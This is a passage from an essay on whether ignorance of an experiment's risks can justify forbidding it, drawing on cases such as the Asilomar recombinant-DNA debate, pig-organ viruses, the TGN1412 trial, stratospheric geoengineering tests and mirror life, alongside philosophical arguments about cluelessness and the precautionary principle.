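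Small steps don't help if the thing being tested can spread by itself. The critics of genetic engineering whom Stich answered feared that an altered gut bacterium might escape and cause an epidemic, and one flask might be enough. Stich replied that four things would all have to happen for an epidemic to occur. Researchers would have to create a dangerous bacterium, and it would have to escape from the laboratory, survive outside, and compete successfully with other microbes. Suppose the chance of an escape is 1 in 1,000, and the chance that an escaped strain survives is 1 in 100. Then the chance of an epidemic is at most 1 in 100,000, even if the other two events are certain. Researchers can estimate the chances of escape and survival with harmless bacteria, so they can calculate this bound without first creating a dangerous strain. The bound assumes that the altered bacteria are no hardier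 than the harmless ones, an assumption that a cautious critic would question.

### Is a deadlock a fallacy?

An argument is circular if it assumes its own conclusion. The objector argues that nobody should run the experiment because nobody knows whether it is safe. That may be a bad argument, but it isn't circular, because the premise doesn't assume that nobody should run it.

Her position can still produce a deadlock:

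1. Nobody may run the experiment until there is evidence that it is safe.
2. Only the experiment could provide that evidence.
3. Therefore nobody may ever run the experiment.

This is unwelcome but not contradictory. If a club admits only people whom a member has already met inside the club, it will never admit anyone new. The members may be foolish to keep this rule, or they may like the club as it is, but they can always follow it.

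The objection is contradictory only if we add the premise that obtaining the evidence must be permissible. People who make the circularity charge assume this without saying so. Many objectors accept it too, since they say "not yet" and ask for more information. The reviewer contradicts herself if she wants ten years of human data before anybody takes the drug and also thinks somebody should be allowed to collect the data. Kass's call for a moratorium had the same problem. An objector who says "never" avoids it, as does anyone who accepts the argument Walters found in Kass and Ramsey that some risks of IVF are unknowable.

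The philosopher Hans Jonas gave a reason to doubt the hidden premise in his work on human experiments. According to Queensborough Community College's *Human Experimentation*, he regarded progress as an optional goal and preferred slower progress to an erosion of individual rights. On this view, people may choose to do without a piece of knowledge if they decide that getting it would require too great a sacrifice.

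### One compound in two experiments

Suppose chemists have made a compound that kills bacteria. Rats and dogs tolerate it, but no human has taken it. The chemists have no particular reason to think it is dangerous to people, but they can't find out whether it is without giving it to someone.

A water company wants to replace chlorine, which works well, with the compound in the water supply of a city of 150,000 people for thirty years. It wants to know whether the compound would cause at least one serious illness for every 50,000 people who drank it for that long. By the rule of three, a trial much smaller than the whole city could not rule that out. A resident objects that nobody knows what thirty years of the compound would do to people. The company replies that her objection is circular, since only the experiment could tell them.

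The company is right that she is asking for evidence that only the experiment could provide, but it would be absurd to go ahead for that reason. The city already has clean water, and nobody needs to know the answer, now or later. In this case, it seems right to deny that obtaining the evidence must be permissible.

Ignorance is part of the reason for this verdict, since lack of consent can't fully explain it. Water companies add chlorine without asking each resident, and few people object to that as strongly as they would to the new compound, because chlorine has a long record and the compound has none.

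Now suppose that a woman has a blood infection that no existing drug can treat, and her doctors expect her to die within a week. She understands that nobody has taken the compound, and asks for it anyway. A committee member objects that nobody should take it until there is evidence that it is safe for humans. If the committee agrees, she will die, and so will everybody who catches the same infection later, because nobody can get that evidence until somebody takes the compound. It would be monstrous to reply that the world can do without knowing whether the compound works. Jonas's view doesn't support that reply either, since he was worried about exposing people to danger for the common good, and she wants the compound for her own sake.

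In both cases we know equally little about what the compound does to people, and the objector can be accused of circularity. The verdicts differ because the woman needs the drug, has agreed to the hazard and is the only person exposed to it. So the charge of circularity cannot by itself establish that an experiment should go ahead, since it would then also justify the water company's experiment.

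The blood-pressure trial falls between these cases. The volunteers have agreed to take part, but they don't need the drug, and patients who already have similar drugs may not need it either. The reviewer could therefore deny, without contradicting herself, that anybody has to find out what the drug does. But her objection would then depend on the drug's low value as well as on ignorance of its effects, and it would be much weaker if the drug were the first to help patients whose blood pressure nothing else controls.

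### How much the charge proves

The circularity charge succeeds against anyone who treats ignorance as a decisive objection to every experiment, however small, but also thinks people should be able to learn whether new things are safe. These views are inconsistent, and the first also has absurd results, since it would leave the woman with the infection to die. But if ignorance is a pro tanto reason, to be weighed against others, it causes deadlock only if it always outweighs them. A committee can count it heavily against the water company, lightly against a greenhouse, and hardly at all against giving the compound to the dying woman.

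Harris and Holm wanted the stronger conclusion that the precautionary principle is invalid as a rule of rational choice, and in 2006 Holm still thought that no amount of context could make it coherent. Ahteensuu (2007) examined the general arguments against the principle and concluded that they defeat only implausible interpretations of it. That seems right about the regress, which depends on setting the thresholds so low that even a laboratory experiment exceeds them. Holm thought people should discuss how to make reasonable decisions under great scientific uncertainty, and he doubted that any single principle would be enough. Someone who gives ignorance some weight, depending on the size of the experiment, can agree with him on this.

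The reviewer can avoid the charge of circularity without giving up her worry. She can accept the four-week trial but object to anybody taking the drug for ten years until a smaller group has taken it safely for one year. Her ignorance about the tenth year is then a reason to limit the next step, and the company can respond by testing the drug in that smaller group.

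## How risks have been studied before the full experiment, and where this fails

In staged testing, researchers increase the scale or exposure step by step and use the results of each step to decide whether to take the next. For example, they might give the blood-pressure drug to a small group for a year before anybody takes it for ten. If this works, it removes the deadlock, because evidence of safety no longer has to come from the full experiment. Staged testing has worked in some famous disputes, but in others people could learn very little about the full experiment from the small steps.

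### Tumour-virus genes in gut bacteria

In the early 1970s the biochemist Paul Berg joined DNA from SV40, a monkey virus, to DNA from a virus that infects bacteria. He planned to put the hybrid into *Escherichia coli*, which would copy it. Invention & Technology's *The DNA Dilemma* describes the objections, led by Robert Pollack of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory. SV40 causes tumours in rodents and can turn human cells cancerous. Because people carry *E. coli* in their intestines, bacteria that escaped from the laboratory might spread the virus's genes from person to person. Nobody knew whether this was possible, and Berg put the experiment off.

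In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists asked researchers everywhere to postpone experiments of this kind, along with any that would give bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance. The moratorium lasted until February 1975, when about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California. The National Academy of Sciences' *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975) gives ignorance of the hazards as a reason for considerable caution, but recommends that most of the work go ahead under containment. Containment could be physical, such as sealed cabinets, or biological, using bacteria that could hardly survive outside the laboratory. The participants wanted stricter containment for experiments that looked more dangerous, and thought a few of these should not be attempted yet.

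Containment allowed researchers to study the danger directly. Volunteers in Britain swallowed a laboratory strain of *E. coli*, and it disappeared from their guts within days. Wallace Rowe, Malcolm Martin and their colleagues at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) then made something close to what Pollack had feared, in a high-security laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland. They used polyoma, a virus that can cause tumours in mice but is not known to infect people, so they could use mice to study the risk to people.

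Israel, Chan and colleagues first needed to know how infectious the polyoma virus's DNA was on its own. In *Biological activity of polyoma viral DNA in mice and hamsters* (1979), they found that injected DNA was 10,000 to 100,000 times less efficient than the whole virus at infecting mice. Even so, injecting a thousandth of a microgram or less was typically enough to infect a mouse. Mice that ate micrograms of the DNA, at least a thousand times as much, did not become infected.

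The team then gave mice bacteria carrying one copy of the complete viral genome. None became infected, whether they ate the bacteria or were injected with them. Some mice did become infected when researchers injected hybrid DNA containing two copies of the genome joined end to end, though this DNA was far less infectious than the virus. Critics reasonably objected that this was a new way for a virus to reach an animal, but there was more reason to fear the virus itself, which laboratories were already handling, than bacteria carrying its genes.

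The mouse experiments tested whether viral DNA could get out of gut bacteria and into an animal's cells. They gave little reassurance about the toxin experiments that the 1974 letter had also covered, because a bacterium carrying a toxin gene could make the toxin in the gut without its DNA entering any other cell. Regulators could still relax the rules for one kind of experiment and keep them strict for the other. NIH loosened its 1976 guidelines several times, and its *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes replacing them with a policy that covers all biohazards and removes red tape for low-risk research.

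### Pig organs and pig viruses

Pigs carry certain retroviruses in their DNA, so breeders cannot get rid of the viruses by keeping the animals clean. HIV belongs to the same family. In 1997 researchers showed that these porcine endogenous retroviruses, or PERVs, could infect human cells in a dish. Nobody knew whether they could infect a patient who received a pig organ, or spread from that patient to other people. In October 1997 the FDA put all transplants of pig tissue on clinical hold while researchers developed tests for infection, according to the reporter Lisa Seachrist.

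Bach, Fishman and colleagues (1998), in *Uncertainty in xenotransplantation*, called for a moratorium on all transplants from animals to people. Fritz Bach, a transplant surgeon, described such transplants as the reverse of vaccination, which protects the population at some risk to a few individuals. A pig organ may help one patient while putting the population at risk, and he wanted the public to have a way of consenting to that risk. Daniel Salomon, a researcher at the Scripps Research Institute, agreed with everything in the paper except its conclusion. Sachs, Colvin and colleagues (1998) argued for caution without a moratorium in *Xenotransplantation-caution, but no moratorium*.

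An FDA advisory panel had already suggested studying animals and patients whom doctors had treated with living pig tissue. *No infection in humans from pig virus* (Indian Transplant Newsletter, 2000) reports that scientists from Imutran, a company developing pig organs, and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention examined 160 such patients and found no PERV infection. Some had received the tissue 12 years earlier. Pig cells had survived in 23 of the patients, for up to eight and a half years, so the virus had had opportunities to infect them. Another 36 or so were taking drugs that suppress the immune system, which might have made them the most likely to catch it.

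By the rule of three, finding no infections among 160 patients implies a risk of infection below about 2% per patient. For the 36 on immune-suppressing drugs, who most resemble future organ recipients, the same rule gives a weaker limit of about 8%. Many of the 160 had only had their blood passed through a pig organ outside the body, a much shorter exposure than a transplant. Bach was also worried about third parties. If surgeons did 1,000 transplants a year, a 2% risk could mean 20 infections a year, and one might be enough to start an epidemic. The study was good evidence that PERVs do not pass easily to people, but it put no upper limit on the harm if one did.

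Animals were an imperfect substitute for patients. In one later experiment, researchers put pig bone marrow and human tissue into the same mice and found pig virus in the human cells, but a mouse virus had carried it there.

In 2022 the first person to receive a heart from a gene-edited pig died two months after surgery. Doctors found that the heart carried a pig cytomegalovirus, which screening had missed, although the virus did not seem to have infected his own cells. For 25 years, researchers had worried mainly about a different kind of virus, porcine endogenous retroviruses (PERVs).

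In 2025 the FDA allowed two companies, United Therapeutics and eGenesis, to begin formal trials of kidneys from gene-edited pigs. United Therapeutics planned to start with six patients and expand to as many as fifty if the early results were acceptable. eGenesis has used gene editing to disable the PERVs (retroviruses carried in the pig genome) in its pigs, which removes a hazard that researchers would otherwise have to measure. The trials, which continue in 2026, include long-term monitoring for pig infections, which helps with any virus that doctors know how to detect.

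### Six volunteers in one morning

On 13 March 2006 a research unit at Northwick Park Hospital in London gave six healthy men the first human doses of TGN1412, an antibody meant to treat leukaemia and autoimmune disease by activating immune cells called T cells. Two other men received a placebo. A regulator and an ethics committee had approved the trial, and monkeys had tolerated a dose 500 times as high.

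Staff gave the volunteers their infusions about ten minutes apart. Within 90 minutes of his dose, each of the six had a violent inflammatory reaction, and all went into intensive care with failing organs. They survived, though one lost his toes and parts of his fingers. If the staff had waited a few hours after the first man's infusion, they would probably have spared the other five.

In this case, a safe test could have revealed the danger. Scientists at a British government laboratory later reproduced the reaction in human blood cells by fixing the antibody to a plastic surface. The company had tested it in solution, where it did very little. The scientists also found that the relevant T cells in monkeys lack the molecule that the antibody attaches to, so the monkeys' good health had been almost no evidence about this danger.

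An official inquiry led by the immunologist Gordon Duff recommended that researchers give a high-risk new drug to one person first and wait before treating the next. It also recommended basing the first dose on an estimate of the smallest amount likely to have any effect, instead of relying on the largest amount that seems harmless in animals. European guidance adopted similar rules in 2007. When a company in Russia later tested the same antibody, it started at a thousandth of the London dose and raised it slowly, and no volunteer had a comparable reaction.

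Staggered dosing doesn't protect the first volunteer, and it protects the others only from harms that appear before their turn. It also works only if someone acts on the warning. In January 2016, in Rennes, France, a man taking daily doses of an experimental drug went to hospital on the evening of the fifth day. The next morning the researchers gave the other five men in his group a sixth dose. The man in hospital died, and four of the others fell ill. Earlier volunteers had taken a single dose twice as large, or smaller doses for ten days, without serious harm.

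### Cooling the planet a little at a time

Researchers can first test a drug on one person, but they cannot test a planet-wide intervention on such a small scale. In 2010 the climate scientist Alan Robock and three colleagues argued that nobody could test injecting sulphur into the stratosphere, which would cool the Earth by reflecting sunlight, without coming close to full deployment. When new sulphur enters an existing cloud, it makes the particles there larger and less effective at cooling, so a small release into clean air cannot show how much sulphur a permanent cloud would need. Any effect of a small release on the climate would also be impossible to distinguish from ordinary variations in the weather.

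Volcanoes support the point about weather. Mount Pinatubo put 20 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere in 1991, and the planet cooled by about half a degree the next year. Eruptions of 1.5 and 2 million tonnes in 2008 and 2009 had no measurable effect on the climate. Offsetting global warming for a few decades might take 5 million tonnes a year, or one Pinatubo every four years. In climate models, that much sulphur dioxide also reduces summer rain in Africa and Asia, which could affect food and water for more than two billion people. Volcanoes are only a rough guide to the full-scale project because they also release ash and erupt in a burst, as *Studying geoengineering with natural and anthropogenic analogs* explains.

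MacMynowski, Keith and colleagues (2011), in *Can we test geoengineering?*, replied that a weaker test could still be informative. They used a climate model to estimate how long one would take, with the formula

σ = 1 / (s × u × √N)

Here σ is the likely error as a fraction of the effect, N is the length of the test in years, and u is its strength in watts of sunlight removed per square metre of the Earth's surface. Offsetting a doubling of carbon dioxide would take a u of about 3.7. The term s measures how clearly an effect stands out from natural variation, and is 0.83 for global temperature and 0.27 for rainfall over India.

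A 20-year test at 1 watt would measure the global cooling to within about 25%. Even after 50 years, the error for Indian rainfall would be about half the size of the effect. A test at half the strength would have to run four times as long to reach the same precision.

Setting a rough limit on the temperature response takes less time than measuring it accurately. A ten-year test at 0.4 watts, about a tenth of full strength, could establish with 90% confidence that the temperature response to full-strength cooling is no more than 1.5°C greater than estimated. This limit depends on extrapolating from a short test, and MacMynowski and colleagues accept that no such test could reveal changes that take many decades, for instance in ocean circulation. They also simulated the cooling by dimming the sun in their model, so their results do not address how particles grow.

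A short test could mislead people about rainfall. In the model, switching the cooling on and off over a two-year cycle changed Indian rainfall up to seven times as much per degree of cooling as a gradual, lasting change did. A test strong enough to measure would itself expose billions of third parties to side-effects. Robock and his colleagues were right that smaller tests can't give accurate regional answers, the kind an Indian farmer would want, but they overstated the case when they said that nobody could learn anything useful about the climate's response at a smaller scale.

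Much smaller experiments can still answer questions about particles and air. Reflective's *Why field experiments will be necessary to understand stratospheric aerosol injection* describes a plan to send up pairs of balloons to study how the stratosphere mixes, without releasing any gas. The British research agency ARIA is funding a project that will expose milligrams of mineral dust to the stratosphere and bring all of it back. Nemet (2026), in *Exit ramps crucial for outdoor testing of stratospheric aerosol injection*, found that plans for early deployment involve about ten million times as much material as the largest proposed experiments. He thinks tests between these two scales could be valuable, but that a testing programme might make deployment more likely whatever the results. He therefore wants "exit ramps", conditions set in advance under which testing must not proceed.

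*Differentiating Solar Radiation Modification Field Experiments* (Redmond Roche, Hernandez-Galindo and colleagues, 2026) describes an intermediate group of experiments that are technically feasible but would probably cross regulatory thresholds. Even harmless experiments have met resistance. SRM360, a website about such proposals, lists three cancelled outdoor experiments, including a British plan to test a very long hose hanging from a balloon. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Solar Radiation Modification (SRM) Primer* (2026), many US state legislatures introduced bills between 2024 and 2026 to ban or strictly regulate outdoor research. If the only worry were damage to the climate, a ban on exposing a few milligrams of dust would be an example of the regress Harris and Holm described. Nemet's worry about momentum is a better reason to restrict small tests, but it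 supports exit ramps more clearly than a ban.

### An organism that nobody should build

Many of the molecules of life can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. All known organisms build their DNA from only one form and their proteins from only one form. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Nobody has made one, but Glickstein and colleagues (2026) say in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* that scientists might be able to in ten to thirty years.

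In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) argued that nobody should create mirror bacteria. The 38 scientists included some who had hoped to create them, and most had at first doubted that the danger was serious. They feared that mirror bacteria could escape many of the defences of people, animals and plants, and many of the natural enemies that keep ordinary bacteria in check. The bacteria might then cause widespread fatal infections and spread too far for anyone to remove. The scientists admitted that their analysis was uncertain. They expected only limited benefits from mirror bacteria, since chemists can make useful mirror molecules, such as long-lasting drugs, without them.

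They also rejected containment, the solution that worked for recombinant DNA, because secure laboratories have accidents and because others could make a less contained version once somebody had made a contained one. The first step is even harder because mirror bacteria don't exist in nature, so there is no record to show how much harm to expect at most. By contrast, polyoma virus was already infecting mice before anybody put its genes into bacteria, and cosmic rays had been colliding with planets long before physicists built colliders.

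The scientists oppose creating mirror life unless compelling evidence emerges that it would not be extraordinarily dangerous. This resembles a deadlock, because getting that evidence would seem to require creating it. But some of the evidence could come from studying how immune systems respond to individual mirror molecules, which doesn't require making an organism. If immune systems dealt with these molecules much better than expected, a main reason for fearing mirror life would weaken. Researchers cannot learn from molecules in a dish how a living organism would spread through soil or the sea, however, so the evidence might never be enough. An objector can accept that result without contradiction if nobody needs the experiment, as with the water company's compound.

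Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, quotes the synthetic biologist John Glass, one of the 38, as saying that nearly everyone agrees the organism should not be built. Ireland also describes how hard it is to decide where research should stop. Adamala and colleagues would restrict work on some of the larger components but not on individual mirror molecules. Stopping too early would obstruct the search for medicines, while stopping too late would leave a reckless researcher with little left to do to build the organism.

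Cara (2026), in *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?*, reports that some scientists are pushing for a ban or heavy restrictions. Others disagree about banning the work now. The long wait before anybody could make a mirror bacterium can support either side, because it leaves time to gather evidence, but a narrow ban on creating the organism would also hardly restrict researchers today.

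In 2026 the White House barred federal funding for mirror-life research as part of a wider policy on dangerous biology. Researchers who break the policy can lose their funding and be barred from new federal life-science grants for up to five years, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the dispute. Congress would have to pass a law to extend the controls to privately funded research, and as of September no government had outlawed mirror-life research. Some signatories of a joint statement against creating mirror life argue in Think Global Health that scientists' self-restraint is not enough.

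### Van de Poel's conditions

Unlike a drug trial, a new technology can turn the whole public into experimental subjects. Van de Poel (2015), in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, starts from a dilemma that David Collingridge described. While a technology is new and easy to change, nobody knows its social effects, and by the time they are known, it may be too entrenched to change. Van de Poel thinks prediction can only partly solve this, so he recommends introducing technologies gradually and learning from mistakes. He proposes sixteen conditions for evaluating experimental technologies, derived from four principles of medical ethics and from codes such as Nuremberg and Helsinki.

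| Principle | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Avoiding harm | 1. No other reasonable way to learn about the risks and benefits<br>2. Monitoring that respects privacy<br>3. Ability and willingness to change or stop the experiment<br>4. Containment of risks as far as reasonably possible<br>5. Deliberate scaling up, to avoid large-scale harm and to learn more<br>6. A flexible design that does not lock society into the technology<br>7. No damage to society's resilience |
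| Doing good | 8. A reasonable expectation of social benefits<br>9. Clear responsibilities for running, monitoring and stopping the experiment |
| Respecting autonomy | 10. Information for the people affected<br>11. Approval by democratically legitimate bodies<br>12. Influence over the experiment for the people affected<br>13. Freedom to withdraw |
| Justice | 14. No vulnerable subjects, unless they have extra protection or particularly benefit<br>15. A fair distribution of hazards and benefits<br>16. Reversible harm or, failing that, compensation |

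Van de Poel treats each condition as an obligation that stronger reasons can override, so breaking one counts against an experiment without necessarily ruling it out. He asks for democratic approval instead of everyone's consent, because requiring that would let one person veto a technology that benefits millions. Bach wanted a similar kind of approval for pig organ transplants. A full-scale sulphur programme would have trouble meeting the condition that people be free to withdraw, because everyone shares the same atmosphere.

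He requires only a reasonable expectation of some benefit, not that the benefits outweigh the risks, because people seldom know enough about a new technology to compare them. Almost any technology that somebody wants to introduce would meet this standard, so most of the protection has to come from the conditions on containment, scaling up and stopping.

### What a staged path needs

Researchers learn about safety from scaling up only if the results of small steps predict those of larger ones. TGN1412 had passed its test in monkeys because the monkeys lacked the relevant molecule, and a small release of sulphur into clean air doesn't reproduce the particle growth that occurs when a cloud is already there. Before each step, it is useful to ask the researchers what result would make them expect trouble at the next. If no result of a dust experiment could change their opinion of full-scale cooling,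 the experiment isn't a stage in testing its safety, though it may be worth doing for other reasons.

Monitoring protects people only if the harm shows before too many others have been exposed. At Northwick Park the harm took about an hour to appear, and the doses were ten minutes apart. A virus can do much more harm during such a delay. Suppose a pig virus makes nobody ill for eight years, and each infected person passes it to one other person a year. The number of infected people doubles every year, so one infection becomes 256 by the time the first patient falls ill. A blood test that detects the virus within a month would greatly shorten the delay, so it made sense for the FDA to insist on tests for PERVs, but no such test exists for a virus that nobody has identified.

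Being able to stop an experiment matters only if stopping prevents further harm. Surgeons can remove a pig kidney, but that may not remove a virus the patient has already caught. If governments suddenly ended a long sulphur programme, the planet would warm much faster than if they had never started, and Robock and his colleagues expected the industries involved to lobby to continue it. Nobody could recall a mirror bacterium that had spread through the oceans. Researchers therefore need more evidence before the first step when the harm would be harder to reverse.

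The blood-pressure drug does fairly well by these standards. Patients can stop taking it, and the company could keep its first group of volunteers two years ahead of everyone else. If the volunteers developed kidney damage in their eighth year, other patients would have taken the drug for at most six years and could stop. Stopping would protect them if the damage came from the seventh and eighth years of use, but not if the first six years had already made it inevitable.

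## Whether unknown harms and unknown benefits cancel out

A company that keeps its first volunteers two years ahead of everyone else will catch many harms in time, but nobody can give it a complete list of what to look for. The blood-pressure drug's unexpected effects might also be good, though the reviewer has assumed they will all be bad. Minoxidil, an older blood-pressure drug, turned out to make hair grow, and people now use it to treat baldness. If a committee knows nothing about the new drug's unexpected effects, perhaps the possible benefits cancel the possible harms, and the committee can leave both out of its decision.

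If unknown harms and unknown benefits cancel out, supporters of the bounding view could argue that a committee can weigh the unknown effects, and that these effects add up to zero. This is a better defence than the claim that nobody can weigh a harm without evidence.

### The symmetry argument

The argument has five steps:

1. An effect that nobody knows anything about is as likely to be good as bad.
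2. The good effects are as large, on average, as the bad ones.
3. So the expected value of unknown effects is zero.
4. Something with an expected value of zero gives no reason for or against an experiment.
5. So unknown effects give no reason for or against an experiment.

An expected value is the sum of the possible gains and losses, each multiplied by its probability. If a drug has a 1 in 1,000 chance of adding a year to someone's life and a 1 in 1,000 chance of taking a year away, its expected value is zero. If the chances stay the same but the loss would be ten years, the person loses about three days on average. The argument that unknown harms and benefits cancel out therefore depends on equal sizes as well as equal chances.

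Even if the argument is sound, it rebuts only the objection that reviewers should assume extra harm for effects missing from the list. A volunteer could still complain that he never agreed to a gamble, even a fair one.

### Hansson's two tests

In *Great Uncertainty About Small Things*, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2005) gives a method for examining objections that rest on what might happen, which he calls "mere possibility arguments". In the negative kind, someone argues that because an act can lead to a bad outcome, nobody should do it. His examples come from nanotechnology, the engineering of very small devices, where people often cannot estimate probabilities.

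The possibility of an unknown harm can be a good reason not to act. Suppose a visitor to an arms factory picks up a new pistol, points it at his own head for fun and is about to pull the trigger. Someone warns him that it might be loaded. There is no reason to think that it is, but he should still put it down. Hansson finds this kind of argument much weaker when it is used to oppose developing tiny devices that carry drugs to a particular organ, on the grounds that severe toxic effects might appear after many years of use. The devices might also cure diseases better than existing treatments, whereas the visitor gains almost nothing by pulling the trigger.

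These arguments are too easy to invent. Almost any act, for example, might start a quarrel that ends in a war. People also tend to notice the possibilities that support what they already think. Hansson therefore proposes two tests.

Under the test of alternative effects, an objection based on a possible harm fails if the same act could lead to an opposite effect that is no less plausible and at least as important. Hansson counts the opposite effect as no less plausible when nobody can tell which of the two is more plausible, so the test does not require probabilities. If the two effects are equally important, the objection fails, but its failure gives no reason to go ahead.

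To apply the test of alternative causes, we check whether the bad outcome is just as plausible without the act. Some critics fear that nanotechnology will widen the gap between people who have access to it and people who don't. Hansson replies that the same is true of any useful new technology, including any that would be funded instead, so this is no reason to stop nanotechnology in particular.

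The reviewer's worry passes the test of alternative causes. If the forty volunteers don't take the drug, no new substance enters their bodies, and the harm she has in mind cannot happen to them. Her worry may fail the test of alternative effects, because the drug might also have an unexpected benefit. Hansson points to the hoped-for benefit of the drug-carrying devices, but the company cannot answer the reviewer that way, because lower blood pressure is the reason for running the trial and the committee has already counted it. The company needs an unknown benefit that is as plausible as the unknown harm.

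### Cluelessness

Philosophers have debated a similar problem about everyday acts. In 2000 James Lenman raised it as an objection to consequentialism, the theory that the rightness of an act depends only on its consequences. He argued that consequentialists have almost no idea what they ought to do, because nearly all the consequences of any act are impossible to foresee.

*Cluelessness* (Greaves 2016) gives the example of helping an old lady across the road. The helper delays other people by a few seconds, and one of them conceives a child later that day. The delay means that a different sperm fertilises the egg and a different child is born, whose actions affect other people for centuries. These effects don't fade, and they probably don't cancel either. If someone tosses a coin and steps left for heads and right for tails, he will on average be about 8 steps from where he started after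 100 tosses, and about 80 after 10,000. In the same way, the unforeseen effects of helping the old lady will almost certainly add up to something much larger than the good it did her, for better or worse.

Greaves accepts this but denies that it matters for decisions, because the expected effects cancel even if the actual ones don't. Helping the old lady might lead to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, but it is equally plausible that leaving her on the kerb would.

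This reply relies on the principle of indifference, which requires people to give equal probability to possibilities when their evidence favours none of them. Lenman rejected the principle, and in its general form it leads to contradictions. Suppose a book's colour is unknown. The probability that it is red is a half if the possibilities are "red" and "not red", but a quarter if they are red, blue, green and yellow.

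If a committee reviewing a drug treats every outcome it lists as equally likely, the probability of harm depends on how it writes the list. If it lists "unexpected benefit" and "unexpected harm", each has a probability of one half. If it lists "unexpected benefit", "harm to the liver", "harm to the kidneys" and "harm to the heart", the probability of harm is three quarters, even though the committee knows no more about the drug. So ignorance alone can't establish the symmetry argument's first premise, that unknown harms and unknown benefits are equally likely.

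Greaves thinks some restricted version of the principle must be right, though she admits that nobody knows how to state it. People rely on it for coin tosses, and medical statisticians rely on something like it when they choose a starting point that favours no result. *Consequentialism and the Principle of Indifference* (2004) similarly concludes that nobody can defend the principle independently or reason about what to do without it. The dictator case is convincing because its two stories match in every detail. A story in which the drug poisons the kidneys has no matching story in which it improves them, because improving a kidney is a different process from poisoning it, and there is no reason to expect the two to be equally common.

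Greaves herself thinks that indifference fails in what she calls complex cases, where there are reasons to expect the unforeseen effects of one act to be better, other reasons to expect them to be worse, and no clear way to weigh them. Her example is giving money for bednets that protect children from malaria. Charity evaluators can estimate how many young children the nets save, but saving them also changes the size of the population, and there are serious arguments both that this is good and that it is bad. The doubt comes from these conflicting arguments, not from a symmetry between equally plausible possibilities, so we can't conclude that the effects cancel out. Greaves considers using a range of probabilities in such cases, which raises the problem of how to choose when different figures in the range favour different acts. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that her distinction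 between simple and complex cases fails, and that cluelessness is a bigger problem than she believes.

A drug trial has unforeseen effects, both good and bad. A volunteer might miss his train home and meet his future wife on the next one. He might equally have met her by not joining the trial, so the committee can ignore this possibility. The drug's unforeseen effects on his body are different, because there is some general evidence about how unexpected changes to a body turn out. *Clues for Consequentialists* helps here by arguing that people can have good reason to think certain patterns of action tend to have better consequences, even if they can't trace the distant effects of a single act.

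### Changing something that already works

Bending a part of a working watch at random will probably make it keep worse time. The human body's design has been developing for much longer than any watch's, so a random change to the body may also do harm more often than good.

In *The Wisdom of Nature*, Bostrom and Sandberg (2008) turn this thought into a question for anyone who wants to improve on normal human functioning: "why have we not already evolved to be that way?" They accept three kinds of answer. First, conditions have changed. The brain makes up 2% of the body's weight but uses about 20% of its energy, so a more active brain would have been hard to fuel for ancestors who were often short of food, but it might be worth the extra energy now. Second, evolution favours whatever leaves the most descendants, which is not the same as what people want. Third, people have tools that evolution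 lacked.

Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe (2021) ask why evolution has not already produced a proposed enhancement, and they advise caution if nobody can answer. Drugs that keep people awake are an example, because sleep does more than save energy and scientists poorly understand its other functions. Their paper, *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge*, compares this caution with G. K. Chesterton's advice that nobody should clear away a fence until he knows why it is there. It adds that one need not believe evolution is a wise engineer to find the question useful.

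The question of why evolution has not already made a change applies to side effects as well as deliberate improvements. The blood-pressure drug's intended benefit is easy to explain, because a stroke at seventy has little effect on how many children someone has, so evolution has not done much to prevent it. An unexpected effect on the kidneys has no such explanation, since nobody chose it to correct anything. It is more like bending a part of a watch, which would probably make the watch work worse.

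The philosopher Russell Powell criticises this sort of reasoning in *What's the Harm?* (2010). He accepts that precaution would make sense in parts of biology if evolution tended to produce optimal, delicately balanced systems that generally matched what people value. He argues that modern evolutionary theory does not support this assumption, though there may be other grounds for precaution.

Powell's criticism is a strong reply to anybody who thinks that all interference with nature is dangerous. But random changes can be harmful on average even if the body isn't the best possible one. There are far more ways to break a kidney than to improve it, even if the kidney is badly built. The criticism matters more for the size of the harm. A body that isn't delicately balanced may tolerate many small disturbances, so a drug with an unexpected effect may do very little damage.

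The record of medicine is hard to use as evidence on whether unknown harms and benefits cancel out. Bostrom and Sandberg cite estimates that medical treatment causes 2% to 4% of deaths in the United States. These estimates show that even attempts to repair the body often go wrong, but they don't count the people whom the same treatments saved. The side effects listed on drug leaflets are mostly unpleasant, but regulators require companies to look for harms, not for unexpected benefits.

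The argument also assumes that the status quo is good. Reducing Suffering's *Precautionary Principle vs. Expected Values* describes a hypothetical case in which paper mills could replace chlorine with a new bleaching agent at no extra cost, but studying the new chemical thoroughly would take years. Chlorine bleaching produces dioxins, which are highly toxic. The new by-products would probably be less harmful, so switching is more likely to help than to hurt, but a rule of presuming they are dangerous would keep the mills using chlorine.

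### Harm that grows faster than its cause

Good and bad effects can also differ in size. Harm often grows faster than its cause. A child who jumps off a half-metre wall twenty times falls as far in total as one who falls ten metres once, but only the second is likely to be seriously injured. When harm grows this way, uncertainty about the size of the cause increases the expected harm.

Suppose a drug's harm is the square of its effect. If the effect is certain to be 2, the harm is 4. If the effect is equally likely to be 0 or 4, the average effect is still 2, but the harm is either 0 or 16, so the expected harm doubles to 8.

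In general, the average of the squares equals the square of the average plus the variance, a measure of how widely the possible effects are spread. In the example, the square of the average and the variance are both 4. Someone who knows less about a drug should usually expect a wider spread of possible effects, so on this assumption ignorance is a disadvantage even if nobody has reason to think the average effect is worse.

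The same arithmetic answers part of Powell's objection. Suppose there is a best level for some salt in the blood, and harm is the square of the distance from it. A person 3 units above that level has a harm of 9. A drug that is equally likely to raise or lower the level by 1 unit leaves him with a harm of 16 or 4, an average of 10. For someone already at the best level, the drug raises harm from 0 to 1. Average harm rises by 1 in both cases, so the argument does not require the body to be perfectly adjusted beforehand.

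But the argument requires harm to grow in this way, and sometimes harm levels off instead. Someone with a severe peanut allergy may react almost as badly to one peanut as to ten, so an even chance of eating none or ten would be better for him than certainly eating five. A committee that knows nothing about an effect also doesn't know whether its harm would accelerate or level off.

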